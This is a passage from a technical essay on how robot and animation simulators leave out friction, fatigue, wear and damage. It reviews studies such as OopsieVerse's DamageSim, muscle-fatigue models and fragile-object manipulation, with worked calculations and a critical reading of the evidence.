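where v is the joint's speed and the other symbols are constants. For the knee, μₛ is 2.4 newton-metres and μ_d is 0.24, so friction takes 4.8 newton-metres at 10 radians per second. The tanh function rises smoothly from zero, which keeps the calculation stable but means that the simulated joint never truly sticks. If the motor applies half the torque needed to overcome static friction, a real joint stays still, while the simulated one creeps at about a third of a degree per second.

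Many simulations leave out static friction, usually without much harm. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it mattered, Lenovo's Saturn Lite, a 32-kilogram, six-legged robot with waterproof joints. Static friction in its lower-leg motors was about nine times as high as in those of the Unitree Go1, a common four-legged robot. Removing the sealing rings reduced this friction by 70%, but the robot needed them to stay waterproof.

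The team compared three ways of preparing a policy for the real robot.

| Simulated joint | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Usual randomisation, no static friction | Walked backwards, fell when walking forwards |
| Actuator network | Walked forwards unsteadily on flat ground, failed on stairs |
| Randomised static friction | Walked steadily and climbed stairs |

The first policy had performed best of the three in a second simulator, so good results there did not predict success on hardware. The actuator network probably failed on stairs because it had learned from flat-ground recordings of the first policy walking backwards, the only direction the robot could walk.

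When the team added the measured friction directly to the simulator, the robot stood still throughout training. The team suspects that friction absorbed the small, random movements that learning starts from. Introducing the friction gradually produced policies that jittered on the real robot. The team succeeded by varying the friction between zero and 1.2 times the measured value, so that some simulated robots could move easily from the start.

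The effect is surprisingly large, since the measured friction was only about 1% of the motor's maximum torque. But the team measured the motors without a load, and gear friction generally rises with load, so friction may have been considerably higher during walking. The paper describes how the robot walked but gives no success rates. Static friction is a convincing explanation for this robot, but the result may not apply to robots with joints that move more freely.

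Friction and delays together can also cause vibration. Hu and colleagues at Apple heard their robot's ankles and wrists vibrate when the policy's commands changed too quickly. The real joints stuck slightly and responded late, so the rapid corrections arrived at the wrong moment. The researchers addressed the problem by penalizing abrupt commands more heavily and varying the delay between 15 and 40 milliseconds during training. They found that a policy's smoothness predicted its success on the real robot much better than its simulated reward did.

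### Fitting the simulator to the robot

*System identification* means adjusting a simulator's parameters until it reproduces measurements from a real machine. The Apple team sent the same commands to a real G1 and a simulated one and compared their movements. The standard model left out the battery's mass, gave the hip motors too little inertia and assumed that motors respond instantly. The real motors delivered only 78–90% of the commanded stiffness, after a delay of 25–30 milliseconds. Fitting the parameters reduced the error in the simulated joint movements from 26.9% to 10.1%. The simulated motors had been too strong and too quick even in ordinary movements, far from any torque limit.

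Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, automated this kind of fitting. Their simulator calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the simulated movement, and a program uses this to adjust the parameters so that the simulated joint moves more like the recorded one. The method needs no torque sensor, only the commands and the joint's measured angles and speeds. In tests on a single motor, the average position error was 0.43 degrees, compared with 0.81 degrees for a neural network trained on torque measurements from a test stand.

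A follow-up experiment tested whether a better motor model leads to better walking. It compared two policies for a small two-legged robot, miniPi, trained with the same rewards and settings and no domain randomisation. Only the motor model differed, with one policy trained on the simulator's default values for rotor inertia, friction and damping, and the other on fitted values. Each policy then controlled the real robot in ten 7-second walks.

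| | Default motor model | Fitted motor model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance forwards | 1.12 m (± 0.13) | 1.64 m (± 0.08) |
| Rotation away from the starting direction | 109° (± 14.3) | 27° (± 6.4) |

The difference is far larger than the variation between runs, and the design rules out most other explanations. However, all ten runs in each column used the same policy, so luck in training remains a possible explanation, and a second pair of policies might have shown a smaller gap. The default model is also a common but weak baseline. Even the better policy covered only about 60% of the distance it would have covered at the commanded speed, so motor modelling was not the robot's only problem.

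### A new motor and a worn one

In the earlier notation, all of these models make f, which describes the robot's movement, more accurate for one fixed condition d, but they leave out g, the damage that each action adds. So a policy can run a motor at the edge of its torque–speed curve all day without breaking any limit in the simulator.

More accurate limits could increase wear, because engineers who trust their motor model can use the motor's whole range instead of leaving a margin. Tao and colleagues set out to use the whole range. Their robot is faster as a result, but its gears and bearings probably carry higher loads than they would under a cautious policy.

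Data are also scarcest where damage is most likely. When Kovalev and colleagues measured braking on their test stand, torques above about 7–8 newton-metres repeatedly damaged the shaft, so they stopped at 5–6. The network trained on those measurements is therefore least reliable for hard braking at low speed. To model the damage itself, a team would have had to keep breaking shafts and record the load each time.

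Hu and colleagues at Lenovo suggest that randomising static friction during training should help a policy cope with worn joints, because wear changes friction. They could not test this, and the method, like other randomisation, would not teach the policy to avoid wear.

Fitting a model repeatedly could at least measure wear. A method like Kovalev's needs only data that most robots already record, so an owner could run it every hundred hours and track changes in friction and damping. The owner would have to do the same with several robots that walk in different ways to find out which movements caused the changes.

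## Simulated people and animals that never tire or get hurt

Animators, biomechanics researchers and interface designers train simulated people with the same methods that engineers use for robots. These characters usually don't tire or get hurt, so a reward for speed or height favours movements that a living body would avoid as exhausting or dangerous. *Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) notes that popular simulated running tasks use simple motors in frictionless joints, and that successful policies typically have unnatural gaits.

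An animated character has no physical body to damage, so hardware trials cannot expose its exploits. Researchers instead check whether it moves like a person, or whether its calculated fatigue matches how tired people say they feel. Both tests are indirect. A gait that looks human can still overload a knee, and an odd-looking movement may be harmless. Some teams also rely on their own sense of what looks natural.

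### A muscle in three compartments

*Muscle fatigue* is a temporary loss of strength through exertion. Many studies of tiring characters use a model that Xia and Frey-Law published in 2008. It concerns a muscle's motor units, the groups of fibres that each respond to a single nerve cell. Active units (M_A) produce force, fatigued units (M_F) cannot, and resting units (M_R) are ready for use. The three shares add up to 100%, and they change at the rates

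dM_A/dt = C − F M_A

dM_F/dt = F M_A − R M_F

dM_R/dt = R M_F − C

F is the rate at which active units tire, and R is the rate at which fatigued ones recover. C is the rate at which resting units become active. If a load requires a share L of the muscle's full strength, C is 10 (L − M_A) while enough resting units remain, and 10 M_R when too few remain. When the muscle has more active units than the load requires, C is negative and the surplus units return to rest.

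*Predicting Mid-Air Interaction Movements and Fatigue Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheema, Frey-Law and colleagues, 2020) sets F to 0.0146 and R to 0.0022 per second for a shoulder, and uses a later refinement that multiplies R by 7.5 during rest. Suppose a person with these values holds a load that takes half of the shoulder's strength.

| Time | Active | Fatigued | Resting |
|---|---|---|---|
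| 1 second | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| 60 seconds | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 74 seconds | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 13% | 87% | 0% |

After 74 seconds, no resting units are left to replace the tired ones, and the arm starts to sink. The active share levels off at R/(F + R), or 13%, which is also the heaviest load the shoulder can hold indefinitely. If the person instead puts the load down at 74 seconds, a minute's rest reduces the fatigued share from 50% to 19%. Without the faster recovery during rest, the share would fall only to 44%.

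The fatigued share ends up at 87% for any constant load above 13%, so it measures effort poorly in long tasks. *Designing Fatigue-Aware VR Interfaces via Biomechanical Models* (2026) therefore compares screen layouts by the gap between the activation a task requires and the muscle's remaining capacity.

### An arm that tires while pointing

Cheema's team trained a simulated arm to point at seven targets arranged in a circle. The reward favored closeness to the target and low effort, and the team compared two measures of effort. The first was shoulder torque as a share of its maximum. The second was the gap between the load and the active share of the muscle in the three-compartment model, which is close to zero for any steady load the muscle can still hold.

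The team tried 26 weightings of each measure, with 25 random starts per weighting. With some weightings, the arm just hung down because avoiding effort earned more reward than pointing. Among the useful weightings, the fatigue-based measure gave faster, more accurate and more relaxed movement than the torque-based one. The team scored relaxation with its own formula, which gives higher scores to a low elbow while pointing and a straight, still, hanging arm during breaks. The formula reflects how the researchers expected a relaxed arm to look, and they did not compare the arm's path with recordings of people.

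Fatigue may not be the only reason for the improvement. By the team's weight and strength figures, holding an arm outstretched takes about 22% of a man's shoulder strength. In the model he can do this for about six minutes, but each round of pointing lasted only one minute. The active share takes about a tenth of a second to follow a change in load, so jerky torques also widen the gap that the reward penalises, and some of the relaxed movement may come from smoothing. Fatigue must still have played some part, because the arms started training with random amounts of it. Adding a smoothness penalty to the torque-based measure would have helped to separate the two effects.

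The team compared the simulated arm with people using data from an earlier experiment by Jang and colleagues. In that experiment, 24 volunteers pointed at targets at shoulder or waist height in four one-minute rounds, with rests of 5 to 20 seconds, and rated their exertion from 0 to 10. The simulated arm's fatigued share, multiplied by one fitted constant, typically differed from the average ratings by 0.66 points. An estimate based on the volunteers' recorded movements differed by 0.58 points, so the simulation was nearly as accurate without any recordings.

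The test was not fully independent, because the values of F and R came from the same experiment. The simulation fitted worst for shoulder-height targets when the shorter rests came first. *NICER* (Dwyer, Irani and Ens, 2024) reports that torque-based models poorly predict fatigue above the shoulder and recovery during rest. Its alternative model adds a term based on measured muscle contraction.

### Strength that shrinks with use

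Cheema, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Fatigued Movements for Virtual Character Animation*, moved fatigue from the reward into the physics. At every moment, each joint's torque limit is

(100% − M_F) × τ_max

where τ_max is its limit when fresh. The character first learned to imitate a recorded movement, such as a backflip or a cartwheel, without getting tired. The team took τ_max from the highest torques it used, then continued training with the shrinking limits. The policy also received the fatigued share of each joint. This extra training was essential, since a policy that had only known full strength fell over when the limits shrank.

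The retrained characters behaved in ways that the recordings did not contain. They kicked and hopped lower and ran more slowly. After several cartwheels, the character stood or walked about until it had recovered enough for another one. In one simulation run, it did three cartwheels, rested for about 13 seconds and then did a fourth.

For the policy to learn this, fatigue had to develop within a training episode of about 33 seconds, so the team set the fatigue rate F to 1. If both studies measure time in seconds, that is almost 70 times the rate for a human shoulder. Motor heat poses the same problem.

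The team also tried the 2020 fatigue reward on the kicking character without limiting its torque, and the character apparently exploited the reward. It kicked low while it was fresh and higher as its calculated strength ran out, the reverse of real tiring. It also jumped higher than the recorded person. Cheema's team thinks the longer flight gave the character more time to "rest" in the air. With the torque limit, a tired character is too weak for such a jump, whatever the reward.

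The evidence that these characters resemble tired people is weak. The only numerical comparison used the original recordings, in which the people weren't tired. For the backflip, the average difference in joint angles on a normalised scale was 0.44 for the character that tired and 0.18 for one that never did. For the cartwheel, the figures were 0.25 and 0.24. A larger difference shows only that fatigue changed the movement. Recordings of exhausted acrobats would be a better test, but the team points out that making them is expensive and risks injury.

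*MuscleVAE* (Feng, Xu and Liu, 2023) applied the model to each of a character's 284 muscles. The simulator uses a muscle's current activation and fatigue to calculate the smallest and largest force the muscle could produce at the next step, and keeps the force within that range. Neighbouring muscles can therefore compensate for a tired one, which a single limit for a whole joint cannot represent.

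Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tired Actor*, trained one policy to copy more than 11,000 recorded movements while the simulated character's strength varied. On 500 walking recordings, the character's steps averaged 0.385 metres, about 5% shorter than the 0.407 metres averaged by a version without fatigue. The character rarely stopped to rest, because the reward required it to match the recording frame by frame. When it ran out of strength, it struggled on and fell. So a fatigue model can produce resting only if the task allows the character to pause.

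The fatigue percentages in this study are hard to relate to a person's strength. The torque limits came from the hardest efforts of another simulated character across the whole collection of movements, and most movements need less than a tenth of those limits. A person with a tenth of their usual strength could not stand up, but a character that started 90% fatigued could still copy 97% of the training movements, and one that started 95% fatigued could copy 91%.

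Cheema's and Zhang's teams also used the same fatigue and recovery rates for the whole body, although real joints tire at different rates. *Fatigue-PINN* (2025) allows separate settings for each joint. *Towards Real-World Identification of Fatigued Muscle Groups via Musculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) uses simulated muscles to diagnose fatigue in people. Its arm model has 63 muscles and comes from MyoSuite, a set of musculoskeletal simulations that run on MuJoCo.

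### Getting up with less strength

A fixed limit on strength can also change how a character moves, even without a model of fatigue. *Learning to Get Up* (Tao, Gou and colleagues, 2022) trained a simulated person to stand up from any fallen position. The reward was highest when the character held its head high and its torso upright, kept its feet fairly close together and did not wander off. At full strength, the character got up with abrupt, violent movements.

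The team then weakened it gradually. Whenever the policy scored well enough, the program multiplied all the torque limits by 0.95, so ten reductions brought them to 60% of their original values. Training stopped when the policy took too long to adapt to the latest reduction. The final limits averaged less than 60% of the original values, and the violent movements had disappeared.

When the character was weak from the start, with torque limits fixed at 60%, 50% or 40%, the policy was unlikely to ever discover how to stand up. Attempts at this task often get stuck in a kneeling position. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes the same difficulty in walking. Characters with very low torque limits never learned to walk, while higher limits earned more reward but tended to produce unnatural movement.

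Tao's team had based the original limits on published measurements of human strength, scaled to the character's body, so the violent movements needed roughly the torques that a person can produce. People seldom use their full strength to get off the floor, but the character had no reason to hold back, and the lower limits made up for that. For the robots whose simulated motors were stronger than the real ones, by contrast, the limit itself was wrong.

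The team based the reported link between weakness and naturalness on their own viewing. Movements that ended with limits of 40–60% usually looked more natural to them than those that ended above 70%. They did not compare the results with recordings of people or ask independent viewers. In a further stage of training, the final characters also learned to follow the same movements up to five times more slowly. A character that had not first been weakened could no longer get up at low speeds.

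As with falling robots, limiting torque does not limit impacts, so a weak character can still drop hard onto its knees.

### Ligaments in a ten-second race

The 2017 Learning to Run contest included a penalty meant to prevent joint injury. Its 442 teams trained a simulated pair of legs with 18 muscles to run as far as possible in ten seconds over small obstacles. The score was

X − λ ∫ √L dt

where X is the distance in metres, L is the sum of the squared ligament forces and the integral runs over the whole race. The organisers set λ to 10⁻⁷, and Kidziński and colleagues explain that this very low value resulted from a mistake.

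With that weight, the penalty was almost zero. If √L had stayed at 10,000 newtons for the whole race, the penalty would have taken 1 centimetre off the runner's score, and the best score was nearly 46 metres. λ would have had to be a thousand times larger for a constant ligament force of 1,000 newtons to take off a metre.

The simulator modelled the ligaments as springs that stiffen towards the ends of a joint's range, so they resisted extreme angles even though straining them carried almost no penalty. The same force could tear tissue in a real knee, but the simulated ligaments recovered fully.

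After the contest, the organisers ran the entries on flat ground and compared them with 20 people running at 4 metres per second. The joints moved broadly as they do in people, straightening to push off and bending to bring the leg forward. But the hips swung through a wider range than in people, and the knees were too bent when the foot landed. The knee bent most about 80% of the way through the stride, compared with 65% in people.

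The weak penalty doesn't explain all of these differences. A deeply bent knee does not necessarily strain a ligament, and the organisers suspected that the hips swung too far because the model could not move its legs sideways. They also suggested adding a penalty for energy use to the reward. They report no test with a heavier ligament penalty, so the contest gives little evidence about whether such penalties work.

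*Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) reports that one team trained policies that used the muscles of only one leg while the other leg followed along. The team corrected this by adding a mirror image of every training example. Simulating realistic fatigue might not have fixed the problem in such a short race, because with the shoulder values from the pointing study, a muscle at full effort loses only about 13% of its strength in ten seconds.

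### Energy cost and natural walking

A popular explanation for how people and other animals move is that they save energy. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose walking speeds, step rates and step widths that kept their energy use near the minimum. This suggests that simply subtracting energy use from the reward would let training find the natural gait.

*Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* reports that muscle-driven models learned to walk much like people when the reward included an energy cost. However, the weight of that cost had to change with the policy's performance during training, and the reward contained other terms. The result supports the idea that energy cost is important, but it doesn't show that energy cost alone is enough.

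In other tasks, effort penalties helped much less. Tao and colleagues found that an energy penalty hardly changed how their full-strength character got up, and raising the penalty gradually did not clearly help either. In the pointing study, the torque penalty easily led to movements that quickly caused fatigue, or that were slow and inaccurate. An effort penalty can improve a movement that the policy has already found, but it may not lead training to a different one.

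*Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* mentions that avoiding muscle fatigue, rather than saving energy, could explain how people walk. These two goals can favour different movements. Suppose a load needs 60% of one muscle's strength, and a second, equally strong muscle could take half of it. If energy use is proportional to activation, using one muscle or both takes the same energy. But in the three-compartment model with the shoulder values, one muscle working alone fails after 48 seconds, while two sharing the load last more than three minutes, so a body that avoids fatigue would use both.

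Many simulations penalise the square of effort, which favours sharing work among muscles, as avoiding fatigue does. If such a simulation reproduces human walking, that does not show whether people walk that way to save energy or to avoid fatigue.

A learned gait can also have human-like joint angles without human-like loads. *Bioinspired morphology and task curricula for learning locomotion in bipedal muscle-actuated systems* compared learned gaits with measurements of people. The joint angles were broadly similar, although the comparison used the three most human-like training runs. The ground forces differed more. When a person walks, the force under each foot rises to two similar peaks, but the force under the simulated foot had one strong initial peak and then declined. The simulated knee also lacked the slight bend that softens each landing in people.

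Penalising the load on a joint changes which muscles a simulated person uses. *Alterations in Muscle Coordination to Reduce Knee Joint Loading* simulated people with limb loss and minimised the turning force that bends the intact knee sideways. When walking and when standing up from a chair, the simulated people used the gastrocnemius, the outer calf muscle, significantly less and the soleus beneath it significantly more. The gastrocnemius crosses both the knee and the ankle, so it compresses the knee joint when it pulls, while the soleus crosses only the ankle. A penalty on energy use would produce this switch only if the switch also saved energy.

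## Robot arms that finish the task by breaking things

A robot arm can damage the things it handles as well as itself. In most simulators, a dropped plate stays in one piece, and a laptop is unaffected when a glass of water spills on it. If the reward depends only on where the plate ends up, dropping it scores as well as setting it down, and may score better because it is faster.

### A health value for every object

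*OopsieVerse*, by Balaji and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, adds the missing damage variable to two household simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. Its plug-in, DamageSim, gives the robot and every tracked object a health value that starts at 100 and can fall to 0, much like the condition d in the earlier equations. Each rigid part has its own value, and the lowest is the object's health. The paper's benchmark, OopsieBench, contains 32 household tasks, most of which have a quick solution that risks damage and a more careful one that avoids it.

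At each physics step, DamageSim takes the contact forces on a part and splits each one into a component along the part's acceleration and a component across it. Force along the acceleration changes the part's motion, as in a collision. Force across it mostly squeezes or stretches the part. Adding up the sizes of the components over all contacts gives F∥ and F⊥, and the damage follows from

load = α F∥ + β F⊥

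damage = Λ × max(load − E, 0)

Here α and β set how sensitive the part is to each kind of force, E is the load the part can take without damage, and Λ is the health it loses per newton above E. Because the formula adds the sizes of the forces, two fingers squeezing an egg from opposite sides count as a load even though their forces cancel.

For a plate, Balaji and colleagues set α to 1, β to 0.5, E to 50 newtons and Λ to 10. Suppose the plate lands slightly tilted, and in one step the counter pushes on it with 52 newtons along the plate's acceleration and 6 newtons perpendicular to it. The load is 52 + 0.5 × 6 = 55 newtons. This is 5 newtons above the threshold, so the plate loses 5 × 10 = 50 of its 100 points. A load of 50 newtons would have done no damage, and a load of 60 would have destroyed the plate in one step.

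An object also loses health for every degree outside its safe temperature range and for every liquid particle touching it beyond a set limit. A laptop can touch 20 particles without damage and loses 5 health points for each additional one. Only OmniGibson models temperature and liquids, and the heat comes from flames and hot surfaces, not from the robot's motors.

### A plate dropped into place

In the task Place Plate, the robot starts with a plate in its gripper above a counter and has to put it on a target. Balaji and colleagues trained policies from scratch with reinforcement learning. The task reward subtracted the distance to the goal at every step and added a large bonus for success. To count as safe, an attempt had to finish with every object's health above 95. With the task reward alone, the policy learned to drop the plate, and almost none of its attempts were safe. When the team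 also subtracted twice the calculated damage from the reward, more than 80% of attempts were safe.

A rough calculation shows why the policy scored higher by dropping the plate and breaking it. A plate released 20 centimetres above the counter lands after 0.2 seconds at 2 metres per second. An arm that lowers it at 10 centimetres per second takes 2 seconds and loses about seven times as many points for distance on the way. If the dropped plate weighs half a kilogram and stops within 10 milliseconds, the average force is about 100 newtons, twice the threshold.

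Place Plate is good evidence that a learner will exploit a missing damage model, because the policy had no demonstrations to copy. But it is a single task from a benchmark designed around such shortcuts, so it does not show how often ordinary tasks reward breakage. A task reward that also penalised the plate's speed on arrival might have prevented the drop without any damage model.

Two more experiments began with policies that had learned by imitating people. In Shelve Cereal Box, the arm has to place a box on a shelf that also holds bottles and a wineglass. The team kept the original policy fixed and trained a second network to choose the random noise that the policy turns into movements. This raised safe completions from 13% to 33%. In Move Cup of Water, the original policy learned from 50 demonstrations, half of them unsafe. It always completed the task, but safely only 20% of the time.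 Fine-tuning with the damage cost raised safe completions to 100%.

In these two cases the policies learned the harmful behaviour from demonstrations, so the results show that a damage penalty can correct such behaviour, not that reinforcement learning produced it. The experiments also compared each fine-tuned policy with the original policy, not with one fine-tuned on the task reward alone, so some of the improvement in shelving could come from extra training. That is less likely for the cup, where the original policy already succeeded every time.

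### Damage copied from people

People who demonstrate a task in a simulator have little reason to be careful, because nothing breaks and they often feel no resistance. *OopsieVerse* tested the effect on trained policies in five tasks, with 30 attempts per policy. On Wipe Countertop, a policy trained on all the demonstrations always finished the job, but safely only 35% of the time. Across the tasks, policies were safer if the operators saw live health bars during the demonstrations, or if the team discarded demonstrations in which any object's health fell below 95.

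*RUMI* (2026) traces the same problem to grip force. A simulated light bulb counted as broken above 10 newtons. Operators who could feel contact held it with an average of 5.7 newtons, while those without this feedback used 18.5. A policy trained on demonstrations from the operators without feedback broke the bulb in all 100 attempts. The policy had copied their grip, so a missing damage penalty in its reward cannot explain the breakages.

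Large pretrained models have similar problems. Balaji and colleagues tested NVIDIA's GR00T, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They did not train it further on their tasks. The table gives six of the eight results.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
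| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Move an item from the counter to the microwave | 20% | 20% |

The paper gives 30 attempts per task, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 attempts better. If there were 25, GR00T opened the microwave door without damage only once. Any loss of health disqualified an attempt, but the damage was not trivial, since average health in the microwave-door task was only 34 out of 100.

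These results show that a robot can complete tasks often and still do a lot of damage. They do not show GR00T exploiting a reward, because nobody had trained it on these tasks. In the last row, every completed attempt was free of damage, yet average health was 29, so the damage must have happened in the failed attempts, which suggests clumsiness.

The test on a real arm also used imitation. One policy learned from demonstrations recorded without health bars, and the other, damage-aware policy learned from the full collection after the team had removed the damaging episodes. With each policy, a Franka Panda arm made ten attempts at shelving the cereal box and ten at pouring water. The damage-aware policy completed 75% of its attempts and the other 70%, but the damage-aware policy completed 13 of 20 safely (65%) and the other only 1 (5%), a gap far too large to be chance. The team judged safety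 by visible accidents, such as a toppled bottle or water on a laptop, so the result does not depend on DamageSim's formula. The result is strong evidence for filtering out damaging demonstrations, but the experiment did not test whether a damage penalty in reinforcement learning makes a real arm safer.

### Limits of the health value

In simulation, DamageSim supplies both the damage cost and the safety score, so a policy that caused damage that the formula misses would still count as safe. Under the robot's settings, with α at 0.01 and a threshold of 70 newtons, a 1,000-newton blow along the direction of the hand's acceleration counts as 10 newtons and causes no simulated damage. A real hand might not survive many such blows. Balaji and colleagues do not report a policy that exploited this, but their safety score could not have detected one.

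People also set the thresholds by hand, and some look arbitrary. A beer bottle starts to take damage at 15 newtons, the weight of 1.5 kilograms, although a real one withstands a much firmer grip. A wine bottle's threshold is 50 newtons. Balaji and colleagues describe the values as rough stand-ins that users can edit. A threshold that is too low may do little harm in training beyond making the robot overcautious, but the reported safety rates depend directly on it.

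Two other features make the totals hard to interpret. The published formula subtracts health at every physics step without accounting for the step's length, so halving the time step would double the damage from a steady squeeze. Loads below the threshold also have no cumulative effect. A plate that survives one knock of 49 newtons will survive a million of them, so DamageSim cannot represent material fatigue.

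Health does not alter the physics either. A plate with no health left is still whole, and the robot can pick it up and place it as before. The damage penalty trains the policy to avoid breaking things, but the policy never trains on broken objects. An engineer can make the loss of an object more realistic by ending the episode when its health runs out, as the team did in Move Cup of Water.

### Parts that break during training

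A simulator can penalise damage without modelling how cracks spread by ending the episode when something breaks. In *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026) trained a simulated arm to push a peg into a hole with about half a millimetre of clearance. If the force exceeded 10 newtons, the peg broke and the episode ended, so the policy forfeited any remaining reward.

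Policies that commanded only the arm's position broke 1.6% of the pegs. The team's best method let the policy choose, in each direction, between commanding a position and commanding a force, and it broke none in 500 attempts. The researchers recorded one break in more than 1,600 insertions on a real arm with a limit of 20 newtons. They also trained policies with unbreakable pegs but reported only those policies' success rates, so the results don't show whether a policy pushes harder when nothing can break.

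Excessive force can also make a real robot fail at once. *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used a penalty of the same form as DamageSim's, proportional to the contact force above a threshold. The team varied the threshold during training and gave it to the policy as an input, so a user can later choose a gentler or firmer setting without retraining. On a real arm, the policy inserted a peg in 84% of 45 trials, compared with 64% or 71% without the penalty, depending on the controller's stiffness. Those differences are only moderately convincing with so few trials. The result for threading a nut onto a bolt was clearer, because the nut always slipped out of the gripper without the penalty.

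Breakable parts can make the task much harder to learn. In *FORGE-plus*, Rah and Oh (2026) simulated fitting a plastic gear onto a shaft and gave each gear a hidden breaking force, about 38 newtons on average. With one of their two grippers, the learner's random exploratory movements broke 40 of 64 fragile gears in one test, and the policy seated only 1 gear in 320 attempts. None of nine training runs produced a policy that could do the task, so Rah and Oh trained one to imitate a scripted expert instead.

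In another test, the robot responded to a jam by pressing 25% harder on each new attempt. With one gripper this broke 96% of the fragile gears, and with the other it never freed a jam. In a simulator with unbreakable parts, both results would look like harmless failures. Limiting the commanded force did not fully solve the problem, because a moving arm can overshoot the limit. Even when the limit was just below a gear's true breaking force, half of the fragile gears broke. All of these results come from simulation, and a single force threshold is a crude model of how plastic fails.

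### Stress inside the object

The same force can be harmless when it is spread over a broad surface and destructive at a corner. Some simulators can tell the difference because they calculate the stress inside an object. Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement*, trained an arm to pick up tofu, which they simulated as a cloud of particles with a stress value for each. They subtracted a cost proportional to

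(0.8 σ_top + 0.2 σ_mean)²

where σ_top is the median stress among the most stressed tenth of the particles and σ_mean is the average over all of them. The maximum alone would be closer to what causes a fracture, but it varied too erratically to learn from.

| Training | Tofu picked up | Highest stress (kilopascals) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 90% | 32.9 |
| Task reward and stress cost | 0% | – |
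| Task reward and 20 demonstrations | 95% | 23.9 |
| Task reward, stress cost and demonstrations | 97% | 17.8 |

With the task reward alone, the policy squeezed the tofu much harder than necessary. Most of the damage was avoidable, because gentler policies picked up the tofu at least as often. But the stress penalty by itself taught the arm never to touch the tofu. Demonstrations gave the policy examples of gentle lifting, and the stress penalty then made it gentler than the demonstrations alone did. The team could also keep the arm from avoiding the tofu by training it first on a rigid block and adding the softness and the stress penalty later.

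For a test on a real arm, the researchers replaced the tofu with wet foam and weighed the water that each grasp squeezed out. The foam lost 42% of its water with the policy trained on the task reward alone and 10% with the policy trained with the stress cost and demonstrations as well. Both policies picked up the foam in all ten trials. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a needlessly hard grip that carries over to hardware. However, the stress cost doesn't explain the whole difference between the policies. In simulation, the demonstrations alone account for between a fifth and three-fifths of the total reduction in stress, depending on how it is measured.

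Wu and colleagues tested the benefit of their fatigue calculation by using real tools until they broke. A robot arm used 3D-printed tools to push a 2-kilogram object or open a door. The team had cut small notches in the tools so that they would fail sooner. Some policies had learned from the task reward alone. Others were also rewarded for the tool's predicted remaining life, but only if they completed the task, because a policy could otherwise preserve the tool by not using it.

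| Task | Uses before breakage, task reward only | Uses before breakage, with tool-life bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | More than 900 |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | More than 1,900 |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

The figures are averages of three trials, and "more than" means the tool was still intact when the team stopped testing. The task-only policies learned to press with convenient but weak parts of the tool. In simulation, the other policies pushed the object almost as accurately, so the task-only policies gained very little from the extra damage.

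These are some of the best data on the effects of leaving wear out of a simulator, because the team counted actual failures. For the door and tool 2, the simulation correctly predicted that the bonus would make the tool last longer, but it overestimated the gain, predicting 6.5 times the original life when the real figure was 1.6. The damage model was still more useful than simply minimising the torque at the end of the arm. A policy that did this performed poorly with tool 2, because the contact point with the lowest torque was also where the stress was highest.

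### Wear in the robot's hand

The fingers of a robot hand contain small motors, gears and cables, and make most of the contact with objects. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, calls durability the first bottleneck to deploying such hands. Companies that install them report that some popular models fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. Leading hands are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, while a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. At that rate, a hand would reach its rated life in one to two months. Pei cautions that this does not predict when hands will need replacing, because manufacturers test with different loads and define failure differently.

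Some research hands are more durable than the worst reports suggest. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a cable-driven hand that opened and closed more than 400,000 times over 90 hours without a cable failing. The paper concludes that cable wear is not a practical limit for research use. That seems fair for a laboratory, but a warehouse robot would make that many grasps in 40 to 50 days, and lifting heavy objects would strain the cables more than opening and closing the fingers. *ORCA* (2025) reports running another cable-driven hand for tens of hours. According to Pei, the ORCA hand's joints dislocate before they break, which protects the hand whatever the policy does.

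Endurance tests like the one on Aero Hand Open repeat a fixed movement, so they cannot show how much a learned policy shortens a hand's life. If a part's life falls with the sixth power of the load, as in the earlier gait example, a policy that grips twice as hard as it needs to would wear the part out 64 times as fast while completing the same tasks. Researchers could measure this effect the way Wu and colleagues did with tools, by running a gentle policy and an ordinary one on identical hands until something breaks.

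## Choosing between damage costs, hard limits and varied training

An engineer who wants a robot to stop gripping, stamping or straining too hard can subtract a damage cost from the reward, set a hard limit that the policy must stay within, or vary the simulator's physical parameters (domain randomisation) in the hope of producing a gentler policy. A damage cost requires an estimate of the harm and a weight for that harm relative to task reward. A hard limit requires only the level that the hardware can withstand. Domain randomisation requires a range for each parameter but no information about damage, so it does little to prevent it.

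### How much to charge for damage

Suppose a robot can walk roughly, which earns 10 points and does 4 units of damage, or gently, which earns 8 points and does 1 unit. It can also stand still, for no points and no damage. The reward subtracts λ points per unit of damage.

| Weight λ | Rough gait | Gentle gait | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | −30 | −2 | 0 |

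When the weight on damage is below two-thirds, the robot keeps walking with a rough gait. Above 8, it does best to stand still. Weights in between favor the gentle gait, but a robot that has only begun to learn cannot walk that way yet. If its first clumsy steps earn 2 points and do 1 unit of damage, any weight above 2 can teach it to stand still before it discovers the gentle gait. In Gran Turismo, fixed penalties for wall contact failed both when they were too small and when they were too large.

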